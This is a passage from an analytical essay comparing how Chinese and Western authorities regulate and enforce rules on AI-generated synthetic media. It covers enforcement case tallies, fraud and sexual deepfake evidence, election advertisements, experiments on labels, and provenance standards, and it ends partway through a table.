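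The clause on literature fits none of the frames discussed so far. In September the CAC published examples from the second phase, beginning with accounts that had used AI to rewrite *Journey to the West* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* with altered characters and lurid plots. The offence is against a national classic. Viewers lose no money and are unlikely to mistake the clips for real footage. Only a regulator that already supervised culture online would be likely to look for such an offence.

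Commercial impersonation did get its own enforcement drive. Digital Watch's *China targets deepfake livestreams of public figures* reports that more than 8,700 items were removed and more than 11,000 impersonating accounts dealt with. Platforms punished more accounts than they removed items in this drive, whereas in the 2026 campaign they removed well over a hundred items for every account they punished. Deleting one video does little against a merchant who can start another livestream an hour later, so the CAC had reason to target the accounts.

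### What happens when a label is missing

In February 2026, five months after the labelling measures took effect, the CAC punished 13,421 accounts and had platforms remove more than 543,000 items (TechNode, 2026). The MLex article *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) called this the first major action on labels that the authorities had disclosed since labels became compulsory.

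The offences that the CAC described went well beyond forgetting to label a synthetic landscape. They included fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and malicious invention of incidents. Missing labels seem to have been an easily proved ground for punishing accounts whose posts were also false.

By May the authorities had removed more than 98,000 accounts, according to OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an incident monitor entry with a computer-generated summary. That exceeds the account totals for both phases of the 2026 campaign, so it must come from a separate count, which may include accounts from the February action. Digital Policy Alert's *China* records that in July the CAC confirmed that short-video platforms had also taken action over the newer rule on choosing a label before posting.

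Companies have been treated more leniently. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that it had found labelling failures in three ByteDance products. These were the video editor Jianying, known abroad as CapCut, the character app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 measures on generative AI and the labelling measures (TechNode, 2026). It summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, but Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details.

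The CAC could have threatened much harsher penalties. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for serious violations, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). A public warning to the maker of the country's best-known video editor still has some effect because competitors also see it.

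On 15 September the CAC published ten enforcement cases, only two of which concerned AI. In one, a Sichuan company ran a WeChat mini-program that answered questions and generated pictures. The company added no visible or embedded labels and had not met the 2018 security assessment rules, so the authorities ordered the program offline. In the other, a Jiangsu company received a warning for running two websites that passed users' questions to several firms' AI models, also without the required assessment.

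The other eight cases involved hacked websites, leaked files and misused personal data, and six of them ended in fines, while neither AI case did. One fine went to a Chongqing property company that had used office cameras to collect more than 5,000 customers' facial records without proper consent. So the CAC does sometimes punish companies for misusing facial data, but it imposed this fine under privacy law, not the deep synthesis rules.

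### The police and AI-made rumours

People in China who post AI-made fakes can be detained. On 26 April 2026, days before the May holiday, a fake video spread online of a glass bridge breaking at the Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon in Hunan, with tourists falling from it. Worried visitors telephoned the site to ask if it was real. Police traced the video to a user surnamed Ma, who had made it with AI to gain followers. A month later, a user surnamed Zhu posted an AI-written article claiming that tourists had been stuck for an hour in a cliffside lift in the same region, and was placed in administrative detention for it. Xinhua's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026) carries the police account of both cases.

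Ma's case reappeared on 24 November, when the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau published ten "typical" cases of AI-made rumours from 2026. Another of the ten closely resembles the false flood in the earlier comparison of labelling duties. A user surnamed Wu posted an AI video of fast-moving water nearly as high as the power lines at a night market in Guangzhou, where there had been no flood.

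Police took "criminal compulsory measures", a term that covers detention and bail before trial, against Ma, Wu and a user surnamed Han, who had posted synthetic pictures of himself in police uniform. The other seven cases ended in administrative penalties and included posts about an invented seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan, a supposed production line for poisonous artificial rice, a norovirus outbreak in four provinces and swapped examination papers. Police said the motive in eight of the ten cases was to attract attention and followers, and they did not allege a political motive in any of the ten.

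The bureau attached the two laws it considered relevant, and neither mentions AI or labels. The public-order statute allows up to ten days' detention for spreading rumours that disturb public order. The other law, an article of the Criminal Law on making up reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police incidents, carries up to three years in prison, or up to seven if the consequences are serious. Someone who faked the bridge collapse with ordinary film editing would face the same charges.

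Police described the harm as disturbance of public order in eight of the ten cases, and as disturbance of examination order in a ninth, even where a person had an obvious complaint. A fan surnamed Wang had forged posts in which an entertainer appeared to complain that a performance had been halted. A civil court would ask about the entertainer's name and reputation, but the police recorded a disturbance of public order. The wording probably reflects the statute more than the officers, since a penalty under the public-order law requires such a disturbance.

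Only the tenth case fits the framing view well. In it, a user surnamed Xing used a public figure's likeness without permission to sell goods in livestreams, and the police called the result misleading and harmful.

In August, the ministry published a separate list of 14 cases of rumours about companies, several of them involving AI, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). Two men had made fake videos of car crashes, including one that showed a branded vehicle and the head of a company. Most of the offenders in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. An AI-made rumour that the founder of an energy drink company would not drink the firm's own product led to criminal detention, according to Securities Times' *清朗AI专项行动首阶段成果公布 2.6万余个账号被处置*.

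In one of the August cases, by contrast, a man in Yangzhou falsely claimed that a company's official video of a car drifting was AI-generated. This resembles the liar's dividend, since he exploited public awareness of fakes to discredit a genuine recording. Chinese police punished him for a harm that the deep synthesis provisions never mention. They justified the punishment as protection for the company's reputation, and the official account expressed no concern about the standing of video as evidence.

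### A tally of the published cases

The table sorts 49 published Chinese cases by the main harm the authority named. Each case is one police matter, or one account, app or company that a regulator singled out. The police column combines the ten November cases, Zhu's article, the three August cases Xinhua described and the energy drink rumour. The CAC column combines the three ByteDance products, the two AI cases of 15 September and the 23 accounts and four sites named on 2 September.

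The two remaining cases came from local authorities. Regulators in Quanzhou fined a company 150,000 yuan after AI copies of Yu Donglai, a supermarket founder, appeared in unauthorised marketing, according to the OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025). Beijing's market regulator handled its first case of false advertising that used AI-forged public figures, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025).

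| Harm named | Police | CAC | Local regulators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour, false information and public order | 14 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| Sexual or violent content | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Impersonation | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Harm to minors | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Missing labels | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fraud or false advertising | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 32 | 2 | 49 |

"Other" covers the rewritten classics, accounts promoting software that posts and comments like a human, and the company in Jiangsu. Some cases could fit in two rows. For instance, the CAC's false-information group included AI presenters used to mislead elderly people into buying things.

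Rumour is by far the largest category in the table, but much of its lead comes from how the lists were made. The police ministry set out to publish rumour cases. The CAC gave most of its headings exactly four examples, nearly always one from each of four platforms, so the equal counts in its column reflect the layout of a press notice. Ordinary fraud hardly appears, probably because officers who handle fraud publish their successes as fraud, whatever software the swindler used. Its near absence from the table doesn't mean that Chinese police ignore AI scams.

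Officials publish typical cases to warn the public, so their selection is still informative. The police wanted people to know that a fake disaster can lead to a criminal case. The CAC also chose its headings, and its September list put distorted classics first, false information second and impersonation third. None of the 27 accounts and sites on that list was there for a missing label alone, although labels had been a main target two months earlier.

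The official finding that a story is false also has to be taken on trust. Two of the November cases involved accusations against institutions, one about swapped examination papers and one about plastic in school uniforms. Police said the users had made the events up, which may well be true, but published no evidence. Officials who punish false claims about schools and examinations will sometimes be tempted to punish true ones.

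### Grok and the Western authorities

The best-known Western enforcement over synthetic media concerns sexual images. EU DisinfoLab reported that after Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people on a huge scale, French authorities raided X's Paris offices and British regulators opened a separate investigation into the tool. The French inquiry also covers alleged unlawful data extraction, so the images were not the only reason for the raid. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) reports that X had already changed course by February 2026.

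Speech law explains some of this focus in the United States, but not in Europe. American judges have blocked several bans on election deepfakes, leaving prosecutors little to enforce, while laws on intimate images have mostly fared better. The exception is Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, whose fate depends on an appeal. French and British authorities aren't bound by the First Amendment, yet their most conspicuous move also concerned sexual images. A simpler reason may be that Grok's victims were identifiable, the harm was plain and one company's product had made the pictures. Investigators usually have none of those advantages with a rumour about an election.

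Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act can't reveal much about American priorities among harms, because the Act covers only one. The number of cases the Federal Trade Commission brings under it will measure the agency's diligence, not whether officials would rather have pursued fake endorsements or fake speeches.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply only in August, so it is too early to compare its enforcement with China's. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took five months to disclose its first major labelling action, even though it is a single national regulator and platforms are used to its orders.

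Companies have also acted on their own. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps from Facebook and Instagram and sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The number also shows how many such advertisements had reached its services in three months.

### What platforms record in Europe

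The nearest European counterpart to the CAC's totals is the Digital Services Act database, in which removals of synthetic media outnumber labels by about 90 to one. Sekwenz also found that Facebook filed about 118 million of the entries and Instagram 31 million. With Threads, Meta's services account for 98 percent of the entries, and X for less than 2 percent. Any preference for removal over labelling in these data is therefore almost entirely Meta's.

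In 98 percent of the entries, the platform had acted on its own initiative. Few entries resulted from formal notices by users or trusted flaggers, the organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise. European governments may have influenced Meta's policies, but these records can't show it.

The European entries cover 31 months and average about 5 million a month, while the CAC's 2026 campaign removed roughly 3 million items a month. The two counts measure different things, but they show that Western platforms also act against synthetic media on a large scale. Platforms do nearly all the deleting on both sides. In China the CAC names the targets and announces the results, while in Europe Meta mostly applies its own rules and files a record.

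### Whether anyone applies the labels

A removal count doesn't show how much unlabelled material stays up. Measuring that requires independently collected posts. In March 2026, Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* found that only 16.5 percent of the AI-generated misinformation it identified across platforms carried a visible mark. Health misinformation was the largest category and included videos of AI avatars posing as medical professionals.

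That rate is probably lower than the rate for synthetic media in general, because people who spread false health advice have more reason than most to avoid a label. The report also appeared five months before Article 50 took effect, when labelling was largely left to platforms' own policies. Repeating the study in 2027 would show whether the law had changed anything.

*Agentic AI Accounts*, by the research group AI Forensics, identified 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI output. Together they published more than 43,000 posts, which drew over 4.5 billion views, or about 100,000 each. The posts included sexualised images of women with childlike features, fake medical advice and racist material, some of it presented as news. The CAC's list of 2 September covers much of the same ground, including fake events and sexual content. A private research group compiled the list of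 TikTok accounts, and by then the accounts had already drawn billions of views.

The closest thing to an audit in China is a test by CCTV, the state broadcaster, of whether platforms made uploaders choose a label. CCTV is not an independent auditor, and it tested only the upload screen. It didn't measure how many synthetic videos on Douyin or Kuaishou carry the right label, as Science Feedback did elsewhere. The CAC's inspections give some idea of how well companies comply. If Jianying and Jimeng AI were failing to label properly eight months into the regime, smaller companies with fewer lawyers were probably doing worse.

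### Which explanation the pattern fits

The published cases are a poor fit for the view that framing explains the difference. In China, 14 of the 15 police cases in the tally were about rumours, on subjects from a collapsing bridge to swapped examination papers, rather than the fraud, faces and trade that officials were supposed to worry about. Western officials' most visible action defended women and children whose pictures Grok had altered, although they were supposed to worry about public knowledge. The framing view does hold up for livestream selling, where the CAC, the police and local regulators all acted against AI copies of famous people, and the CAC ran a drive specifically against them.

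Police wrote about such rumours in terms of panic and order. Their descriptions don't quite support the possible defence that the rumours are an epistemic threat and that Chinese enforcement therefore shows a frame scholars had overlooked. In Rini's account, the danger is that citizens lose a way of checking what powerful people tell them, and a police force that decides which reports are rumours is one of the powers they would want to check.

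Older internet controls explain the Chinese pattern better than ideas about deepfakes do. Police relied on provisions that make no mention of AI. The CAC began both campaigns with products and labels, cited its 2018 security assessment rules in both AI cases of 15 September, and treated missing labels as a further ground for acting against posts it already had reasons to remove. The CAC's concern for literary classics is also hard to trace to any theory about deepfakes. This explanation fits the drives against undressing apps and fake celebrity livestreams less well, since there the CAC seems to have responded to particular scandals and to complaints from the people copied.

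Speech law explains much of the American enforcement record but little of the European one. European authorities are free to pursue more cases than they have so far, and the newness of their rules and the difficulty of proof probably explain this better than constitutional limits do.

### Data that would settle it

The CAC almost certainly has the most useful numbers already. During the first phase of the 2026 campaign, it opened a channel for public complaints about AI. Comparing the subjects of those complaints with the subjects of the 11.6 million removals would show whether officials acted on what people complained about. If most complaints were about scams and faces used without permission while most removals were about rumours, that would strongly support the institutional explanation. National figures for AI-assisted fraud prosecutions would fill the largest gap in the tally above.

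In Europe, the public Digital Services Act database gives a category of violation for each entry, such as scams, sexual content or harm to elections. Sorting the synthetic media entries by category would show which harms Meta cited in its 150 million decisions, though these would be Meta's judgments, not a government's. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could publish how many removal requests platforms receive under the TAKE IT DOWN Act and how many they refuse.

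An outside researcher could also run the same test on both sides. The researcher would make three synthetic clips without metadata, showing a flood, a celebrity selling eggs and a politician taking a bribe, then upload each from ordinary accounts to Douyin, TikTok and Instagram and take them down after a few hours. Repeating this a few hundred times with new clips would show which fakes each platform's software looks for when nobody has complained.

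## Whether the two framings answer to different harms

Enforcement records show which harms officials pursued, but not how common those harms were. Officials may simply have responded to the most common ones. If synthetic media mostly cost people in China money, while Western voters mostly encountered deepfakes of politicians, then each side regulated the harm it had, and neither framing nor older institutions need explain much. This explanation holds only if the harms differed between the two sides and came before the rules.

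### Fraud

Voice cloning was an early problem in the West. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (Cavedon-Taylor, 2025) recounts how criminals in 2019 imitated a chief executive on the telephone and persuaded an employee of a British energy company, who knew the executive, to transfer $243,000. The best official figure for the United States comes from the FBI, which counted more than 22,000 online crime complaints that mentioned AI for 2025. Losses in those complaints came to about $893 million, out of nearly $21 billion for all online crime. Victims decide whether to mention AI, so the count misses those who never noticed that a voice was cloned and includes some who wrongly suspected AI.

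China publishes less data. In August 2023 the Ministry of Public Security announced that police had solved 79 cases involving AI face-swapping and arrested 515 suspects. Police solved about 437,000 telephone and online frauds that year, more than 5,000 for each face-swapping case. The comparison is rough because the 79 cases may cover a longer period and may not all be frauds, and police may not record what software a fraudster used. Dao Insights' *Deepfake fraud in China* says the size of the problem is hard to know because the country's crime figures are opaque.

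Retellings sometimes exaggerate famous cases. Dao Insights writes that 47,000 people paid for eggs after seeing a fake video of the diver Quan Hongchan, but People's Daily gave that figure as the number of units sold. Some buyers may have ordered several boxes or never seen the fake. The largest case that Dao Insights cites took place in Hong Kong, where an employee sent HK$200 million (about $25.7 million) to fraudsters who used a deepfake of her boss to order the transfer. Hong Kong has its own legal system, and the CAC's rules on deep synthesis don't apply there.

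These figures show that AI fraud occurred in both China and the West, and that it was a small part of all recorded online fraud in each. They aren't enough to conclude that it was worse in China.

### Sexual images

The most quoted statistic about deepfakes is that 96 percent are non-consensual pornography. It comes from a 2019 report by Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection and later became Sensity. They counted 14,678 videos online, many of them on websites dedicated to such pornography. The figure is a share of video files, so it excludes cloned voices and still pictures.

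Two victim surveys give a better idea of the harm, though their estimates differ widely and neither covered China. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2 percent said somebody had made or shared synthetic intimate images of them. An earlier survey of 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand put the figure at 14.1 percent, according to *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024). That survey also covered ordinary digital editing and threats to share images, which probably explains much of the gap.

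Sippy and colleagues surveyed 1,403 British adults in mid-2024, matching the sample to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Half recalled seeing a deepfake of a celebrity and 34 percent one of a politician. On average, 15 percent recalled seeing each of the harmful kinds, which included pornography, scams and health misinformation. So sexual deepfakes can make up most of the files counted even though people are more likely to recall seeing a fake politician. But a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her may be harmed far more than a viewer who scrolls past a fake prime minister.

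Actual harm can explain why Virginia and California acted on sexual deepfakes in 2019, but not why Texas started with elections that year or why Congress took until 2025 to act on sexual images.

### Elections before 2026

China holds no competitive national elections, so deepfakes of candidates are the one harm that only Western countries could face on a large scale. Few had appeared when the first laws passed, and the feared surge had still not happened by 2024, when more than half the world's population lived in countries with major elections.

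In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to read the news so that the government couldn't punish a real one. For the deceptive half, they estimated that a video editor or voice actor could usually have made similar content cheaply without AI. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, in which fakes made without AI, such as misleadingly edited clips, outnumbered AI fakes by about seven to one.

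Kapoor and Narayanan's 78 cases include only those that journalists noticed. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that most similar databases had fewer than 100 entries. A Purdue University team that also collected posts by ordinary users had just under 500, going back to 2017, and Brookings warns that even this collection is far from representative. Kapoor and Narayanan's proportions are therefore more useful than their total, but even the proportions may be off, because a convincing fake that nobody exposes never enters a database.

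Researchers also found little evidence that deepfakes changed election results. A study of ten countries in 2023, cited by Cavedon-Taylor, concluded that they had little influence on outcomes, and the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the 2024 European elections, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* (2024). Sixteen American states had passed laws by then, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

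### The midterms of November 2026

Campaigns used synthetic media in the American midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-made advertisements through the year.

| Count | Advertisements | Spending | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
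| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million | Greenwood |
| After the election | – | $187 million | Deck |

The first two rows come from Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the third from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), and the last from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Deck adds that Republican-affiliated groups made 90 percent of the advertisements and that spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. The multiple implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 on such advertisements in 2024, so it mainly shows how little of this spending anyone had counted then.

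Researchers at Wesleyan included an advertisement if it carried an AI disclaimer, if the press or an advertising tracker had reported it as AI-made, or if their own staff had identified and confirmed it. They call the total an underestimate. It also includes advertisements that are not deepfakes, because one that used AI only to draw a gloomy skyline would qualify. Some were deepfakes by any definition. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes a realistic video of a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

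In September, 69 percent of the advertisements had no disclaimer. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the share above 70 percent in October. *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (FiftyPlusOne, 2026) reported that at least 29 states had laws on AI in campaign advertising, but no federal law requires a disclaimer and many state laws cover only deceptive uses.

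James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often depicted in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas, which had banned deceptive election deepfakes in 2019. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republicans suffered heavy losses generally, and that their strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. Election results are a poor test of the advertisements because a president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and an advertisement can move some votes without changing who wins. Nobody has published an estimate of how Talarico would have done without the fakes.

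In a poll that Rafferty (2026) reports in *Scripps News poll*, 40 percent of voters said AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign. The figure leaves out anyone who hasn't realized they were fooled, and it may include people who were thinking of genuine videos. Experts told the broadcaster CNA that the real damage might be deeper divisions and lost trust (*Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, 2026). These are the harms behind the epistemic worry, and election results can't measure them.

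### What experiments show about belief and doubt

Experiments can separate two fears that the Western framing runs together, that people will believe fakes and that they will stop believing genuine recordings.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed 5,750 Americans a news feed containing a made-up scandal. Some watched a deepfake video of it, while others heard audio or read text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but the audio and text were about as convincing. When participants then tried to tell real videos from fakes, party loyalty strongly affected their accuracy, but only on the real videos.

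In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British adults a fake clip of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. About one in six believed it and about one in three weren't sure. Those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. This result is closer to the general distrust that Rini expected than to mass deception.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024). Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician from a written report or video, then read a made-up response. In some versions the politician said that nobody can know what is true any more, and in others that opponents had invented the story. Both claims raised support for the politician among supporters and opponents alike, more than apologising or keeping quiet did. They worked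 against written reports but were largely ineffective against video, and they didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

This result fits badly with the idea that deepfakes create the liar's dividend. If deepfakes undermine trust in video first, denials should have worked best against video. But Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments before convincing video generators were widely available, and video may since have lost the advantage they found. Repeating the video experiments now would cost little and be more useful than almost any other study on this subject.

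Warnings about deepfakes seem to cause the doubt they are meant to prevent. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warning people made them more likely to think real political videos were fake and didn't help them spot fakes.

### What labels do

Labels have a similar problem. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. Participants assumed that AI had done all the work with nobody checking it.

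Labels had less effect in a Chinese experiment. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content Labels* (Li and Yang, 2024) tested labelled and unlabelled material on more than 900 participants and found that the label barely changed how accurate or credible people thought the material was. Readers in China may be more used to AI material, or the test may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

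A label's wording also affects what viewers think was done to an advertisement. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates* (2024) describes an American experiment in which people who saw Michigan's label, which calls an advertisement manipulated, mostly assumed ordinary video editing had been used, as did people who saw no label. Participants thought of AI only when the label mentioned it, as Florida's does. The labels could also hurt the candidate who ran the advertisement, which gives campaigns a reason to leave them off.

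Synthetic media may still influence people who believe the label on it. A researcher named Schiff, quoted by The Express Tribune (2026), said that disclaimers don't seem to stop false advertisements from persuading voters. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed people a deepfake of somebody confessing to wrongdoing. Many who had read a warning and accepted that the video was fake still let it influence their judgement of the person's guilt.

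A label reading only "AI-generated" does little to counter a false video and makes a true one somewhat less credible. China requires such labels most widely, so it runs the greater risk of discrediting honest material. This risk makes the EU's exemption for text that an editor has reviewed look more sensible.

### The sceptics and the replies to them

Habgood-Coote disputes the basic premise of the argument for a crisis, that viewers can believe a recording without trusting whoever made it. Rini's claim that recordings serve as a backstop for testimony depends on this premise.

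Habgood-Coote thinks viewers were never independent in that way. Someone who watches the news relies on camera makers, editors and broadcasters, just as someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it. Photography survived digital editing because the professions that depend on photographs punish manipulation, a point Habgood-Coote takes from the philosopher Dominic Lopes. People have always broken the rules, for example by slowing footage down or reusing old clips with new captions. Deepfakes add more violations, so trust should fall by degrees and needn't collapse.

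A change of degree can still be large. In the bribed senator example, fakes becoming cheaper to make cuts a viewer's justified confidence from 98 percent to 36 percent. Habgood-Coote's best answer is that those numbers depend on who publishes the video, and a newsroom with something to lose will keep its rate of fakes low. That answer works for a broadcaster's video but much less well for an anonymous clip on a phone.

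Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, concludes that the backstops worth improving are institutional, not digital. In the podcast *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), he places deepfakes in a centuries-long history of fakery. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* agrees that a certificate of authenticity is worthless to people who distrust the certifier, but points out that the institutions that would have to certify content are losing trust. This is a serious problem for Wilde's remedy, and equally for labels.

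Cavedon-Taylor argues that deepfakes have plainly harmed women, but that by 2025 there was no evidence they had disrupted an election. Cavedon-Taylor answers the objection that disruption will come once the fakes are perfect by arguing that cloned voices were already good enough to fool employees who knew the speaker, that a hurried viewer on a small screen doesn't need a perfect fake, and that a repellent fake can taint a candidate even if nobody believes it. If the technology was already good enough, something else must have prevented the disruption. Cavedon-Taylor suggests that politics was already so full of spin and lying that deepfakes could add little, and draws the bleak inference that a more truthful politics would be more vulnerable to them. Cavedon-Taylor offers this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and no experiment has tested it directly.

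Defenders of the epistemic worry can object to counting disrupted elections, because Rini expected a slow erosion of trust. NPR (2024) quoted an observer of that year's elections who thought AI had polluted the information ecosystem to the point where "people just started to give up". Walker's (2026) *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* reports experts' concern that voters would come to doubt what is real. Slow erosion is compatible with almost any single election, but repeated surveys of how far people trust video would test for it. One early reading is mildly reassuring. Most people in Sippy and colleagues' 2024 sample still trusted online audio and video, although most weren't confident that they could spot a fake.

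### Propaganda in India and Taiwan

The strongest evidence that the word "deepfake" has misdirected attention comes from outside both China and the West. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on 64 hours of interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. The interviewees in Taiwan were fact-checkers, officials, journalists and others who track manipulation. Those in India also included people who make the material, such as political consultants and influencers.

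Fact-checkers in both places had expected realistic fakes that attacked candidates, but saw few. Daepp and colleagues sort what did appear by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the content praised or attacked the person shown. Indian creators often made it obvious, with a label or a cartoonish style, because an openly artificial video was less likely to damage their reputations or get them sued. They wanted to persuade people, which didn't require deceiving them about where the video came from. The same logic applies to a case NPR describes in Indonesia, where a party recreated the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, to endorse its candidates and didn't need anyone to believe he was alive.

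The interviewees in Taiwan worried most about volume. AI lets one operator reword a message hundreds of times so that it looks like the opinion of many people and gets past filters that search for copies. It also makes it easy to translate messages and tailor them to small audiences. Each post can be true, and a label on each one wouldn't reveal that they all came from the same source.

The study describes what 72 people noticed and did, so it can't show how common each use was. It includes no propagandists from Taiwan, one researcher coded all the interviews, and creators in India had an obvious reason to describe their own work as open and harmless. The finding about volume is also based on what fact-checkers inferred, though Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

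### Was the Western harm real, feared or misnamed?

Sexual deepfakes were a real harm from the beginning, but the epistemic framing tended to draw attention away from them. Deepfakes of candidates were only a feared harm when Texas legislated. They are now in use but have not been shown to affect results, though 2026 is the first election in which they were common enough for an effect to be worth looking for.

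"Loss of trust in genuine recordings" is partly the wrong name for this harm. In the experiments, people did doubt genuine material, and politicians can benefit from that doubt, but it affected written reports more than video, and warnings and labels increased it. A lawmaker who took this evidence seriously would focus less on marking synthetic content and more on helping people confirm what is genuine, as California's rule for cameras is intended to do once it takes effect.

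The simpler explanation, that each side regulated the harm it faced, fits the evidence poorly because fraud and sexual abuse occurred in both China and the West. Several of the main rules also came before the harms they named were common. The explanation fits better for ZAO and livestream selling, where complaints in China came before the rules.

### What the Chinese framing left out

The Chinese framing centres on fraud, stolen faces and trade, and it leaves out deception by the government. Enforcement against rumours doesn't cover such deception either, because the authorities decide what counts as a rumour.

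The omission has practical consequences in Taiwan. On the day of the January 2024 election, accounts that Microsoft's threat analysts linked to the Chinese Communist Party spread a fake recording of Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics maker Foxconn, endorsing a candidate. Gou had left the race two months earlier and had endorsed nobody. Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state use AI-made content to try to influence a foreign election, though it has some stake in the account because it sells security services and employs Daepp. The recording was the kind of political deception that Western scholars had predicted. The deep synthesis provisions govern services offered inside mainland China and do not address what the state or its supporters do to voters elsewhere.

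Western rules are hardly better on this point. In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph that made an arrested protester appear to be crying. State laws on election deepfakes didn't cover it, because she wasn't a candidate, and neither did the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because the picture wasn't intimate.

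## What the differences mean for international coordination

China, the EU and many American states have rules on labels or provenance, and all of them punish fraud and sexual deepfakes in some form. One view is that these subjects should be the easiest for governments to agree on, because none would have to accept a new idea. Yang and colleagues take roughly this position, arguing that the Chinese, European and American approaches reflect different values and legal traditions but lay a foundation for "international coordination and rule convergence".

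Sceptics reply that officials in Beijing and Brussels use the same words for opposed aims. Both can call for traceability or for action against disinformation, but the Chinese officials want to manage public opinion, while the Europeans want to keep political debate open. An agreement in those words would therefore be either meaningless or useful mainly to the Chinese police. Events in 2025 and 2026 support the optimists on fraud and the sceptics on politics, while the evidence on labels is mixed.

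### Reading a Chinese label abroad

Content Credentials is the main Western system for recording where a file came from. Its specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that grew out of projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, the specification's basic unit is the manifest, a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The software that makes a picture computes a digital fingerprint of the file, puts it in the manifest and signs the manifest with a certificate. A checking program later recomputes the fingerprint, which won't match the original if someone has altered the file.

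The Chinese embedded label is simpler. In Geopolitechs' translation of the national standard, it is a line of text in the file's metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC", for AI-generated content. Companies may add a digital signature but don't have to. A program that checks only for C2PA's Content Credentials will therefore miss the Chinese label, and vice versa.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran into this problem in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of platforms' compliance with EU law. In September 2026 they made 17 pictures and videos with ten AI tools, checked each file for marks, and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. A day later they recorded which posts the platforms had labelled automatically.

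Files from two Chinese generators, Kling and HappyHorse, had the Chinese field set to 1, which means the content is definitely AI-made. The public checking tool for Content Credentials returned "error" for these files and for files from Luma, an American generator whose output had no machine-readable mark. The tool therefore could not distinguish a correctly marked Chinese video from an unmarked one.

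| Tool | Marks in the files | Uploads that platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Content Credentials and Google's own watermark | 7 of 7 |
| CapCut | Content Credentials and a visible mark | 5 of 7 |
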